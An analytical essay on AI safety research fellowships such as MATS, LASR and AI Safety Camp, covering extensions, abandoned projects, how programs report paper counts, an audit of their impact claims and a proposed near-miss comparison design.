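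It would be fairer to compare fellows who narrowly got an extension with those who narrowly missed one. MATS turned down 14 people in 2024, too few for a useful answer from a single cohort. With three cohorts a year, it could collect enough cases in a few years if it recorded how close each decision was. But applicants who are turned down may find another way to finish their paper, which would make the extension's effect look smaller.

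### Extensions at other programs

SPAR's extensions are much less formal. Its three-month program has "options for extension", and SPAR says many mentors and mentees continue working together. Extending is easy because mentees are part-time and usually have another source of income. A mentee who works ten hours a week can continue for three more months without giving up a job, but that adds only 130 hours, about as many as a full-time MATS fellow works in three weeks. SPAR's project grants cover only research expenses, not salaries.

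Constellation has replaced Astra's separate extension with a single longer term, so fellows can plan a larger project from the start and don't have to apply again partway through. A separate extension lets a program stop funding a weak project after three months, and fellows who find that research doesn't suit them can leave without breaking a commitment. MATS uses the option to stop funding sparingly, since it accepts four out of five extension applicants.

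Some mentors also plan on an extension from the start. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* describes how its author, a fellow in early 2026, spent about five of the program's 12 weeks on small exploratory experiments with a team led by Alex Turner and Alex Cloud. Most other teams apparently took two weeks or less to choose a project. Five weeks of exploration is reasonable when most fellows can expect another six months, but it would be reckless if a paper were due in week 12. An extension can therefore improve the choice of project as well as give fellows more time to finish it.

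### What the extra months cost

An extension delays a fellow's entry into a permanent job, though not necessarily into safety work. Someone who starts at MATS on January 19, 2027 and takes the full twelve-month extension will finish around late April 2028, 15 months later. In that time, a fellow who went straight to a job would have gained more than a year of experience and probably earned more.

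The extra months didn't reliably lead to a job in 2024 either. Of the 18 fellows who answered the follow-up survey, 11 were working full-time on AI safety and four were doing some safety-related work. The other three had no job or funding five months after the extension ended. MATS called this a partial failure of its support for departing fellows.

Three people are too few to estimate an unemployment rate, and nothing shows that the extension caused their difficulties, since they might have been out of work sooner without it. MATS did identify several problems that more research time doesn't solve. Some fellows had no backup plan when their first choice didn't work out, and some lacked the technical skills or experience that employers wanted. More than 60% of respondents to the earlier survey worried about meeting the requirements for technical jobs, including the three to five years of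 engineering experience that some top labs asked for.

Many fellows hoped to join the safety team of a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone doing so by December 2024. One person joined such a company in a job unrelated to safety. Six respondents were doing independent research and four were pursuing a PhD, which had been the first choice of two of them. Another fellow had co-founded Decode Research. The job market has changed since then, so these outcomes are a poor guide to a current fellow's chances, but they show that a fellow can spend four more months on research and still not get the job the paper was meant to help with.

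Fellows enjoyed their independence, but it left some of them isolated, and others had trouble with motivation and productivity. Of those who had signed up for the London office, 58% used it regularly and 17% came rarely or never. Remote fellows had fewer chance encounters. MATS considered adding regular progress meetings and optional deadlines, which seems an easy improvement for people whose mentors are also less available.

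Fellows can reduce the delay by looking for jobs during the extension. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* recommends waiting until then, because newcomers gain more from impressing a mentor during the main program than from applying for jobs. Its author also suspects that MATS designed the extension partly so that fellows wouldn't have to take the first well-paid job that comes up, which might involve making AI systems more capable rather than safer.

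But interviews take time away from the paper. According to the same account, MATS is happy for fellows to leave early if they find full-time work. If the first author of an unfinished paper leaves in the third month of an extension, the co-authors have to finish it without them or hope the new employer allows them time to work on it.

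## What happens to projects after the cohort ends?

After a cohort ends, some teams submit a paper and see it through review, which can take more than a year if the first conference rejects it. Others only post a preprint, or a piece on a forum such as LessWrong, where many safety researchers publish informally. Sometimes another researcher takes over the work. The remaining teams drop their projects, and outsiders may never learn that the projects existed.

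No program appears to publish the share of projects started that led to a paper or any other public result. The closest figure is MATS's estimate that about 75% of its spring 2024 extension fellows published in some form, but only half of those fellows answered its survey, and MATS had selected them for an extension.

### AI Safety Camp's list of outputs

AI Safety Camp keeps a public spreadsheet of what its teams produced in its first nine editions. It has 84 entries, each labeled as a paper, a blog post or software. Many teams have several entries, and one paper appears twice. Grouping the entries by team and leaving out three posts by individuals gives 55 projects. The table counts each project once, by its most formal output.

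| Most formal output listed | Editions 1–8 | Edition 9 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Draft of a paper | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Post, sometimes with code | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Code only | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Only a promise of something later | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 39 | 16 | 55 |

Ten of the 55 listed projects (18%) have a paper. Of those ten, one reached the main track at NeurIPS and one reached the main track at ICML. Two others have journal articles, three have workshop papers, and the remaining three have only preprints or manuscripts on the list. More than half of the 55 projects have a post and no paper.

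These figures probably understate what a full-time program would achieve. AI Safety Camp describes itself as "primarily a learning-by-doing training program". For its eleventh edition, which ran about three months, it planned stipends of $1,000 per team member and $1,500 per research lead, and only for people who said the money would help. A MATS fellow gets more than that in a week. Many camp teams also never intended to write a machine learning paper, including one that made a tabletop role-playing game about an AI takeover.

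The list's main weakness is that teams add their own projects, and a team with no output normally has no reason to do so. The first eight editions therefore have no entries in the bottom row of results. A rough check is possible only for the ninth edition. AI Safety Camp reported that this edition began with 26 projects, but ten of them are missing from the list, and five of the 16 listed have only notes such as "drafting". Going by the list alone, 15 of the 26 projects (58%) produced nothing that an outsider can read or run, and two (8%) produced a paper.

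The true number of projects without an output is probably lower. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* links to a separate page of summaries and outputs for that edition, so some of the ten missing teams may not have filled in the spreadsheet. Nobody seems to have updated the ninth-edition entries for a long time, either. One manuscript is still "under review" for ICLR 2024, which stopped taking submissions months before that edition began, though the note may just be the standard line that ICLR's template prints on drafts.

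The spreadsheet also has no column for rejections or for why a team stopped. One comment mentions a team that reached the final round of a grant competition and lost. The team's only listed output is code.

### A project that took almost four years

Of the documented successes on the list, the one that took longest began at the first camp, in early 2018. James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse worked on reinforcement learning in "Newcomblike" environments (named after a puzzle in decision theory), where the outcome depends partly on someone else's prediction of what the learning agent will do. They published the work in December 2020. NeurIPS accepted it as a spotlight, a distinction given to a minority of papers, for its 2021 conference, almost four years after the camp.

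This paper could wait because it was theoretical. A proof about learning agents doesn't go out of date when a new language model comes out, but experiments on the models of early 2018 would have looked dated by late 2021. The case is therefore more encouraging for fellows with unfinished theory than for those with half-finished experiments on last year's models. It is also only one successful project, from an edition with only two team projects on the list.

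Other teams progressed in smaller steps. In the fifth edition, Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and colleagues studied agents that keep their skills in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal there. They published two forum posts, had a poster accepted at an ICML workshop, and then had a paper accepted at the main conference. A team working on agents with several objectives has posts under the fifth and sixth editions and a journal article under the seventh. Later camps may have served as an extension phase for that team.

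A project can continue after a forum post, which can be a first version that attracts comments and collaborators. But for 30 of the 55 projects, a post is the most formal output anyone has added to the list.

### Why projects stop

Fellows often leave for jobs or degrees before finishing their projects. The first author gains most from a publication, so when that person leaves, the others have less reason to work on it in their spare time. One camp team published several posts even though its research lead fell ill at the start of the program and often had other commitments. A conference paper needs someone to keep the argument coherent for months, so the team might not have finished one with its lead so often absent.

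Lack of ability is probably a smaller cause. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors thought 77% of the fellows they evaluated could get a paper into a top conference within the next year. By that December, probably fewer than half of the extension fellows who answered MATS's survey had work accepted anywhere, including workshops. Mentors may have been generous, and the year wasn't quite over, but the gap suggests that many people who could have published a paper hadn't yet done so. MATS also found that some alumni felt stuck after the extension because they lacked collaborators, funding or a research direction.

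Losing the program's computing budget can stop a paper even if its authors want to continue. Reviewers often ask for the same experiment on a larger model, which may cost thousands of dollars. If no employer will pay for it, a former fellow has to answer that the experiment is too expensive, and reviewers seldom raise their scores in response.

Mentors soon have new fellows to supervise. MATS's winter 2027 cohort starts less than seven weeks after its autumn cohort ends. A mentor who supervises both may well receive reviews of the autumn fellows' ICML papers while helping the winter fellows with their first experiments. The new fellows will tend to get the mentor's attention because they are in the office asking questions.

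Some projects stop because of what the team found, or because others found it too. AI Safety Camp (2025) includes several such cases in its project summaries from the tenth edition. One team of four tested using linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect deception. After about six weeks, they submitted a workshop paper concluding that the probes were competitive with asking another language model to judge. Apollo Research reached a similar result at about the same time. Independent replication makes the finding more credible, but main-track reviewers would ask what the second paper adds. The team ran further experiments for two months, then started on a different problem, for which it won computing time.

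Another team in that edition studied the errors of sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler parts. The team had two possible explanations for the errors. It got stuck on the first while trying to train another analysis tool, and its tests of the second were inconclusive. In the same three months, the team also completed a separate study of whether language models plan ahead when they write code.

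First-hand accounts of abandoned cohort projects are hard to find, probably because few people want to advertise them while looking for work. One candid account comes from a grant recipient whose project seems to have had no link to a cohort. He told Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, that he had planned to write a literature review in six weeks and never finished it. He called the project a failure but thought someone could still rescue it. Meanwhile, three publications by other people had filled part of the gap, which shows that an unfinished review can lose its value even if nothing is wrong with it.

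A paper can also fail because nobody is responsible for it. When the reviews arrive, former teammates in different cities may each assume that someone else will organize the reply. Half of the discussion period may be over by the time they work out who still has the data. This is the easiest of these problems to prevent, because the team only has to decide who is responsible for the paper before anyone leaves.

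### Handing work to someone else

A later cohort can sometimes continue a project, but the new fellows need details that authors usually leave out of publications, such as which settings failed, which dataset had errors and which result the original author never quite trusted. The original author may not remember these details a year later.

A poor handover can waste much of a fellow's time. The missed introduction in MATS's 2024 extension may have set new fellows back several weeks, and three weeks would be a quarter of a twelve-week program. This was a comparatively easy case, because the earlier work was by an alumnus whom MATS could have contacted.

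MATS considered keeping detailed records of current and past projects to catch overlaps between cohorts. Mentors can't always spot these overlaps, because mentors also change between cohorts and a fellow may pick up an idea from a different stream. Without records, the program relies on someone happening to remember the earlier project.

Handovers also go wrong for mundane technical reasons. Fellows in the same extension asked for better guidance on storing experimental results and managing software packages within a team. If a team has trouble finding its own results, someone who takes over the project later will find it even harder.

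### Grants to finish a paper

Outside funders sometimes pay for the last stage of a project. A donor's page on Manifund lists $16,047 for four MATS fellows to scale up gradient routing before an ICLR deadline. This new method controls which parts of a neural network learn from which data. The grantees reported to Manifund that they had posted a preprint, revised it during ICLR's review and resubmitted it to ICML. They said the money was critical for one of the paper's results tables. Two of them were also writing a research agenda based on the work and advising further projects.

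That is about $4,000 per fellow, which is little compared with the cost of the fellowship. The resubmission implies that the paper did not get into ICLR, but the team still had the people and the results to try again. The grant is not the only reason, since fellows who apply for money before a deadline are already determined to finish.

Manifund's *Compute funding for five mentored AI safety research projects* is a larger request, for $83,332, from a doctoral student and Astra fellow who mentors about nine people. Some of the five teams come from MARS, another mentorship program, and most aim for NeurIPS 2027. The money is for computing, access to commercial models and first authors' travel to the conference. The mentor can move 20% of it between projects if some stall.

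In the application, the mentor expects a null or messy result to be the most likely problem for any one project, and notes that participants are early in their careers and busy with other programs and applications. The MARS teams have co-leads, and the mentor promises to keep a project going or close it honestly if a lead leaves. A second lead is probably more useful than the contingency money for computing, because someone has to respond to reviewers. The grant pays no stipends, so it helps only teams whose time someone else already funds.

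The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supported many people new to AI safety, also funded work to finish projects. Longterm Wiki's *6-month support for self study and development in ML and AI Safety* records a grant whose goals included an academic paper from an AI Safety Camp project on moral reasoning in language models. The camp's list has no entry for that project, but something may still have come of it. At the high end, a former participant recalled in a discussion of AI Safety Camp's finances that a follow-up grant for one camp project was about $125,000. The median was $20,000 in initial funding, according to Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organizers commissioned.

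Nobody outside the fund can fully count its finishing grants. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 327 grants over 16 months, but 52 recipients had asked the fund not to publish reports about theirs. Grants described only as "upskilling" or "research" may also have paid for time to work on an old paper.

The Long-Term Future Fund has closed because its managers decided to step back, as they explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Its successor supports individuals as well as organizations, but EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes early-stage grants for new projects, typically of $10,000 to $150,000. A fellow who needs four weeks to write up an old project would need $6,400 at MATS's current stipend. That is less than the new fund usually gives, and the fund wasn't mainly set up to support such work. Staff at the program that ran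 the cohort already know the project and could decide faster.

### When dropping a project is right

Many projects should end with the cohort. Ten weeks can be enough to learn that a method doesn't beat a simple prompt, and another 160 hours of writing won't change that. A weak submission also takes up reviewers' limited time. A fellow with a job offer at a safety organization will often do more good by starting there than by spending three months of evenings on a paper with a small chance of acceptance. If programs treated every unfinished paper as a failure, fellows would choose safer questions and keep working on them for too long.

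Even so, the team should share what it tried. Cohort programs are unusually likely to repeat their own failures, because each round brings new people to the same mentors and much the same research agendas. Suppose a fellow spends 80 hours finding out that an idea doesn't work and could write up the result in four. The write-up saves time on average if it has more than a 5% chance of sparing one later fellow the same 80 hours. The chance seems higher than 5% for an obvious idea in a popular area.

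Leaving negative results unpublished also distorts the published evidence. If five teams independently test a useless method, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one of them gets a positive result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If one team does and only that team publishes, readers see one success and none of the four failures. Later fellows may then spend weeks trying to build on an effect that doesn't exist.

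Still, a newcomer's experiment may fail because of a bug, a poor prompt or a model that was too small, and a confident post saying "this doesn't work" could put others off a good idea. The mentor of the five projects on Manifund argues that a clean null result is still publishable, such as finding that AI monitors don't become more lenient when the AI they are watching expresses distress. That is right if the experiment could have detected the effect. Most abandoned cohort projects probably end with messier results, which belong in a short note rather than a paper.

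### Cheap ways to lose less

A useful note would fit on one page. It should give the question, the models and data, the settings the team tried, the result and the reason for stopping. It should also say whether the team confirmed that its test could detect a known effect, so that readers can tell a real negative result from an inconclusive one. The sparse autoencoder team in AI Safety Camp's tenth edition did much of this in one paragraph, describing where it got stuck, what remained inconclusive and which small experiment someone should run next.

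Programs can ask for the note in the last week, while fellows still remember the details and have a stipend. Some mentors at companies may not be able to publish it, and some fellows won't want a public record of a failure. An internal archive that later cohorts can search would avoid most of these problems, although other programs couldn't see it.

Code is worth releasing with the note. Eight projects on the camp's list have only code, which other people can still use. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, included one team's software for testing side effects in her collection of safety resources. But a repository without instructions, software versions or raw results may take a newcomer longer to understand than to rewrite. A fellow from another team can test the repository by trying to reproduce one figure before the cohort ends. An AI agent can now do much of the tidying,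 as long as a fellow checks that the results stay the same.

For a paper under review, the team should name one person to read the reviews on the day they arrive and organize the response. Someone with a predictable schedule and access to the code may be a better choice than a first author in the second week of a new job. That person should already be an author, because ICLR doesn't let teams add anyone after the abstract deadline. A fellow from the next cohort who ran the missing experiments in November would get no authorship on that submission.

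The program should also reserve some computing money for responding to reviewers. One week of a MATS fellow's computing budget, or $2,000, would pay for a modest extra experiment without a new grant. The mentor could agree in advance to set aside a few hours during the discussion period, since its dates are usually public by the time the team submits. Former MATS fellows have asked for mentoring and research management after the extension, but MATS doubted that this would be worth the cost. Providing help only in the two weeks around a paper's reviews would cost much less.

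Finally, programs could list every project they start and update each one's status a year later. AI Safety Camp would only need to add the missing teams and a column for why work stopped. Some alumni won't reply, but "no response after two emails" would still be more informative than no entry. The program could then publish a completion rate.

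## How many papers do the programs report, and do the programs cause them?

Programs seldom publish completion rates, but most advertise their fellows' papers, usually in recruitment posts. *LASR Labs* (Riggs and Robertson, 2025), for example, gave LASR's figures for 2023 and 2024 while inviting applications for a later cohort. The table lists each program's latest figures and a few older ones that count something different.

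| Program | Figure | What it counts | Out of | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 65% | Fellows who "published work" from the fellowship | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 80% | Fellows who "produced papers" | Fellows in "previous cohorts"; no number | By January 2026 | Anthropic |
| LASR, NeurIPS 2025 | 3 | Main-track papers | No total | Late summer 2026 | LASR Labs |
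| LASR, spring 2025 | 50% | Papers at NeurIPS, track not stated | The cohort's papers; no number | Early 2026 | LASR Labs |
| LASR, 2024 | 5 | Papers at NeurIPS workshops | 5 papers | September 2025 | Riggs and Robertson |
| LASR, 2023 | 4 | Teams with a paper at a NeurIPS workshop or at ICLR | 5 teams | September 2025 | Riggs and Robertson |
| MATS | Over 215 | Research publications in four years | Over 630 researchers | August–September 2026 | MATS; MATS |
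| SPAR | No number | Projects at ICML and NeurIPS | No total | Late 2025 | SPAR |

SPAR's claim is the hardest to use because a handful of acceptances over several years would make it true, and its fall 2025 round alone had more than 90 projects. Pivotal isn't in the table because it lists employers and satisfaction scores for its 129 alumni, but no papers. It warns that satisfaction scores are easy to game and are not the same as research impact.

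### Why the figures can't be ranked

Anthropic's 65% and LASR's 50% aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counts fellows and LASR counts papers. For example, a program might have 12 fellows in four teams, each of which writes one paper. One paper gets into the NeurIPS main track, two get into NeurIPS workshops and one stays a preprint. The program could truthfully claim that all its fellows produced papers, that 75% of its papers were at NeurIPS, that 25% reached the main track, or that it produced 33 papers per hundred fellows.

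LASR requires a paper from every team, so it should score close to 100% every time on Anthropic's older measure. Anthropic's figure would be smaller if it counted papers instead of fellows. Its advertisement lists three past projects, each with at least two people besides the mentors. If two fellows share each paper, the 130 or more fellows who have published represent about 65 papers.

Anthropic's two figures don't match either. The percentage for "published work" is lower than the one for "produced papers", even though "published work" is a looser description and its examples include Petri, a software tool for testing models. The most likely reason is that the program has grown quickly and many fellows joined recently. If 80 of the first 100 fellows had published and 50 of the next 100, the total would be 65%, and more of the second group might publish later. But larger cohorts may also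 publish less, and Anthropic hasn't released the figures by cohort that would settle the question.

MATS's announcements over about a year show how much a single program's numbers can shift. The last column is simple division.

| Announcement | People | Output | Citations | Papers per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, for winter 2026 | Over 450 | Over 115 "arXiv papers" | Over 5,200 | 26 |
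| MATS, for summer 2026 | 446 | Over 150 papers | Over 7,400 | 34 |
| MATS, for autumn 2026 | 527 | Over 200 publications | Over 12,300 | 38 |
| MATS, August 2026 | Over 630 | Over 215 papers | Over 17,000 | 34 |

MATS first counted arXiv papers and later counted papers and publications, which may account for some of the early growth. It probably also changed how it counts people, since their number fell slightly between the first two announcements. Papers per hundred people fell from 38 to 34 when MATS added about 100 people to its total, roughly the size of the summer 2026 cohort, which had barely finished. Without them, the last figure would be 41, so the fall doesn't mean that fellows became less productive.

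In a May 2026 analysis of alumni publications, apparently an internal MATS document, 56% of fellows from five recent cohorts had at least one publication of any kind. This figure is closer to the share of fellows with a paper than any of the ratios above. It is compatible with 34 papers per hundred people because several fellows often share a paper.

In the same data, publication rates depend heavily on how long ago the fellows finished. By May 2026, 76% of the summer 2024 fellows had published something, compared with 59% for summer 2025 and 14% for winter 2026, whose fellows had finished only weeks earlier. So if a program doubles its intake, its publication rate will fall for a year or two even if nothing else changes, and will recover once the program stops growing.

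It can also be unclear whether a figure includes workshop papers. All five of LASR's 2024 papers got into NeurIPS workshops, while LASR's post for its summer 2026 cohort reports that half of the spring 2025 papers got into "NeurIPS". That is a decline if the figure includes workshops, but a large improvement if it covers only the main track. It probably means the main track, since LASR gives it as an example of papers at top conferences. MATS's 75% for its 2024 extension is looser than any of these, because MATS also counted forum posts and code.

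LASR's sample is also very small, at five papers. If each paper had a 55% chance of getting into a workshop, all five would still get in about one time in twenty. Five out of five is good evidence that LASR's papers usually get into workshops, but not that they nearly always do.

### How the papers compare with other submissions

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS have each accepted between 20% and 30% of main-track submissions in recent years. If NeurIPS accepted half of LASR Labs' spring 2025 papers into the main track, their acceptance rate was about twice the average. LASR reports three main-track papers at NeurIPS 2025. These may be that half, which would mean the cohort wrote six papers, but one of the three could be an expanded 2024 workshop paper.

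Six papers leave a lot of room for luck. If LASR had submitted six papers of average quality, each with a 25% chance, the probability of three or more acceptances would be:

$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{6}{k}\,0.25^{k}\,0.75^{6-k} \approx 0.17$$

An average set of papers would therefore do this well about one time in six. LASR's result is encouraging, especially for teams of newcomers, but only a second cohort with similar results would make luck an unlikely explanation.

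An acceptance rate also applies to a single submission, while programs usually report where a paper ended up. A paper with a 25% chance at each attempt has a 58% chance of being accepted within three attempts (1 − 0.75³). The true figure for a cohort would be lower, because a paper that two sets of reviewers have rejected is probably weaker than average. But if a program waits two years and then reports that half of its papers are at top conferences, the papers may be of ordinary quality and their authors unusually persistent.

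Safety papers have become common at these conferences. One group used a language model to classify every paper the three conferences had accepted since 2019 from its title and abstract. The group counted 999 safety papers at ICLR and ICML in 2026, 8.3% of accepted papers, compared with nine at all three conferences in 2019. Another classifier might give a rather different total, because the boundary between safety and neighboring subjects such as fairness or factual accuracy is unclear, but the growth is too large for that to explain.

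The count for all three conferences rose from 370 in 2024 to 744 in 2025, so a program that doubled its main-track papers over the same period only kept pace with the field.

The group also searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgments for safety organizations. It credited 48 main-track papers to MATS as the main organization, more than to any other. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, had 46 and Google DeepMind had 42, though Google DeepMind staff appear as authors on many more. If all 48 are among MATS's 215 publications, at least 22% of MATS's publications are main-track safety papers at the three big conferences. The real share is probably higher, because the search could miss an acknowledgment late in an appendix, and it left out NeurIPS 2026 and every smaller conference, including ACL, where MATS's work on steering won its awards.

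This is the best available figure for the number of main-track papers MATS has produced. It comes from people outside MATS who published their data and code, so other programs could check their own papers the same way.

The group could retrieve the text of 954 papers from 2026, and 150 of them had a link to an organization or funder on its list. The other 84% apparently came from people who published safety research without help from those organizations or funders. Some fellows might also have published without a program.

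### What fellows believe

In a reply to critics, Kidd quoted a MATS alumni survey, about two years old, in which 78% of respondents thought their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without MATS. A further 10% of alumni said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. These add up to 102%, so either the groups overlap or the percentages have different bases.

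A fellow who was 80% sure of publishing anyway could honestly choose "possibly," and Kidd's figure combines these fellows with those who thought they would probably have failed. Only 46% of alumni answered the survey, and those who did had to guess what they would have done without the program.

The same survey found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. One critic considered this the most significant result, because people that motivated would probably have got into alignment research anyway. But these alumni said they would have joined *MATS* unpaid, which could equally mean that they badly wanted a mentor and didn't know where else to find one.

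There is better evidence that part of MATS's publication rate comes from whom it admits. The working analysis from May 2026 tested whether fellows' applications predict who publishes later. It measured this with the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen fellow who published had a higher predicted chance of publishing than a randomly chosen fellow who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUC was between 0.72 and 0.78 for the four cohorts, and the applicant's existing publication record was the strongest predictor in the two most recent ones.

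The analysis tested its predictions on the same fellows it had used to make them, which exaggerates accuracy, and its samples were as small as 21 people. Still, it is unsurprising that people who had written papers before MATS wrote more of them afterwards. A program that selects such people will have a high publication rate even if it teaches them nothing. The analysis can't show how much MATS added, because it includes only people MATS admitted.

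### An audit of 17 programs

In 2026, an evaluation specialist checked what 17 programs had published about their own effects. The specialist was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs. The 17 included MATS, SPAR, LASR, Astra, ERA, the Anthropic Fellows Program and AI Safety Camp, along with some organizations that mainly run courses or place people in policy jobs. The specialist used AI to find the figures, then checked each one against the live page.

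| What the program had published | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome, including overheads | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Limitations alongside its headline figure | 2 |

Every program that discussed its counterfactual relied on participants' own reports. An AI search can miss documents, but Kidd responded to the audit at length and did not cite a comparison group it had missed. ML4Good, a training program that wasn't on the list, published an impact assessment the day before it replied to the audit. The assessment included response rates, costs and caveats but no comparison group. ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

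The auditor also noticed that the highest figures tended to appear in the least careful documents. For example, LASR's claim that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security appeared only in recruitment posts. MATS published fuller reports, which gave more modest figures and described some of the figures' limitations. Comparing headline percentages therefore tends to favor the programs that explain their figures least.

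AI Safety Camp was the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The camp had run on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and had never received a grant from a major funder. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton used camp data to estimate its cost-effectiveness. To keep the estimate conservative, the assessors generally counted an effect as negligible if they couldn't measure it well. They also warned that people who seemed to move into safety research after the camp may not have needed it, because it attracts people who are already interested.

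That warning applies even more strongly to programs that accept only a few percent of their applicants. AI Safety Camp, despite its modest record of papers, might therefore have a larger effect than a selective program with an impressive record, but nobody has the data to tell.

Kidd thought AI Safety Camp had paid for an assessment because its fundraising had gone badly, whereas well-funded programs had little incentive to commission one. That is plausible, but the lack of incentive is itself a problem. If funders gave millions to the other programs without asking for a published comparison, those programs had no reason to make one.

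He added that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, had done several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact, and that these might be better than an independent study because the funder employs many of the best evaluators in the field. He later clarified that he would prefer a capable independent team if one existed. His argument is somewhat persuasive for judging whether a research direction makes AI less dangerous, since experts disagree even about widely used methods. It is much less persuasive for papers, because anyone can look up whether a person has published, and people outside the funder can't be reassured by an analysis they can't see.

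Kidd said MATS was working on its own updated impact analysis. MATS does not appear to have published it by early October 2026.

### Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants

The auditor proposed comparing the lowest-scoring applicants a selective program admits with the highest-scoring ones it rejects. This would take little work because selective programs already score their applicants and reject most of them. The two groups are likely to be similar, so if the admitted group publishes much more, the program is a plausible cause.

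The formal version is a regression discontinuity design. Suppose that *X* is an applicant's score, *c* is the cutoff, and *Y* is 1 if the applicant publishes a paper within a fixed time and 0 if not. The estimate is the jump in the publication rate at the cutoff:

$$\tau = \lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X = x] \;-\; \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X = x]$$

The first term is the rate just above the cutoff, and the second is the rate just below it. Better applicants may publish more on both sides of the cutoff, which produces a slope, but only admission should produce a sudden jump. In a small program, the auditor would compare the two groups directly, without a regression.

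The comparison is fair only if score differences near the cutoff are mostly noise. The auditor cited a senior researcher who had re-rated the promise of 60 junior safety researchers. The average rating had barely moved, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and the two strongest performers had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Changes of that size would easily reorder applicants who were half a point apart, though one researcher's ratings are weak evidence.

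A study would have four steps:

1. Choose the outcome and the analysis in advance, and post them publicly with a date.
2. List the people just above and just below the cutoff in past rounds.
3. Look up both groups' papers in the same way, ideally without knowing who was admitted.
4. Compare the rates.

The third step is easy to get wrong because a program that asks its alumni for their papers but searches the web for everyone else's will find a larger share of the alumni's papers. It should search conference proceedings and arXiv for both groups.

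The auditor suggested using full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome, with publication as a secondary outcome. Eighteen months also suits the conference calendar, because a MATS applicant who receives an offer in mid-November 2026 could submit a paper to NeurIPS in May 2027 and, even after two rejections, hear from ICML around month 18.

MATS has already done part of the work by matching fellows' application data with their later publications for the May 2026 analysis. The remaining step is to do the same for rejected applicants. The auditor noted one legal complication, that applicants provided their data for a selection decision. To use the data in a study, a program would need their consent or a documented justification, and it should not report on individuals. Future application forms could include a consent checkbox.

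Finding the cutoff at MATS is harder than the proposal suggests. In the summer 2026 empirical track, about 600 applicants with the highest central scores advanced to the stage where mentors ranked them. This cutoff is sharp, but the 590th applicant had little chance of an offer, so crossing it hardly affected who became a fellow. The useful comparison is within each stream, between the last person to get an offer and the first person on the waiting list. Whether the person on the waiting list gets in often depends on whether someone else declines, which is close to chance.

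LASR would be easier to study than SPAR because LASR's staff run the admissions, while SPAR's mentors can take as many mentees as they like and may have no cutoff.

### What happens to the people who just miss

Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) used this design to study early-career research grants in the Netherlands. Over the next eight years, applicants just above the cutoff received more than twice as much research funding as those just below it, partly because those who missed out applied for less money afterwards.

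Similarly, an applicant whom MATS narrowly rejects may conclude that research isn't for them and stop trying. The study would then overstate MATS's effect, because part of the gap between accepted and rejected applicants would come from the rejection itself, which nobody would experience if the program closed.

Other near-miss applicants will be admitted somewhere else, which makes the program's effect look too small. Someone MATS turns down in November might join LASR or SPAR a few months later and publish from there. MATS also encourages people to reapply, and says it routinely accepts candidates after numerous attempts. It runs three cohorts a year, so many of the best near-miss applicants could become fellows before the 18 months are over.

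Removing these people from the comparison would be a mistake, since they are probably the most determined members of the group. The usual solution is to keep everyone in the group the first decision put them in, then adjust for how many took part. If 90% of those above the cutoff joined the program and 20% of those below it joined later, the cutoff changed participation by 70 percentage points. A 10-point gap in publication rates would then imply an effect of about 14 points (10 ÷ 0.7) for the people whose participation depended on the decision.

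### How many applicants a study needs

Suppose that 60% of the marginal fellows publish within 18 months, compared with 45% of the near-miss applicants. These rates are invented, but a 15-point effect would be large enough to matter. A study normally aims for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

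$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[\,0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.45 \times 0.55\,\right]}{(0.60 - 0.45)^2} \approx 170$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The difference between the groups is squared in the denominator, so detecting a small difference requires far more people.

| Marginal fellows who publish | Near-miss applicants who publish | People needed in each group |
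|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | About 390 |
| 60% | 45% | About 170 |
| 65% | 45% | About 95 |
| 75% | 45% | About 40 |

If 30 fellows in each MATS cohort count as marginal, MATS would need six cohorts to reach 170, which would take two years at its current pace. LASR runs about two rounds a year and might have five marginal participants in each, so it would need 17 years. The full regression version often needs around three times as many people, because it also has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of a higher score.

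Near-miss applicants are much easier to find than marginal fellows. Pivotal typically accepts about 3% of applicants, so it rejects about 32 for each one it accepts. With three near-miss applicants per marginal fellow, the test in the example would need about 112 fellows instead of 170. Going further down the list of rejected applicants adds people but makes the groups less alike, which limits how much this helps.

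A better solution is for programs to pool their data, as the auditor recommended. Seven programs with 25 marginal fellows each would have enough data for the example from a single round. Scores from different programs wouldn't be comparable, but the analysis could measure each applicant's distance from their own program's cutoff. A hiring manager who commented on the audit warned that even members of one panel can use the same score to mean different things. This makes scores noisier, which weakens them as a measure of ability but does little harm to a comparison of people near the cutoff.

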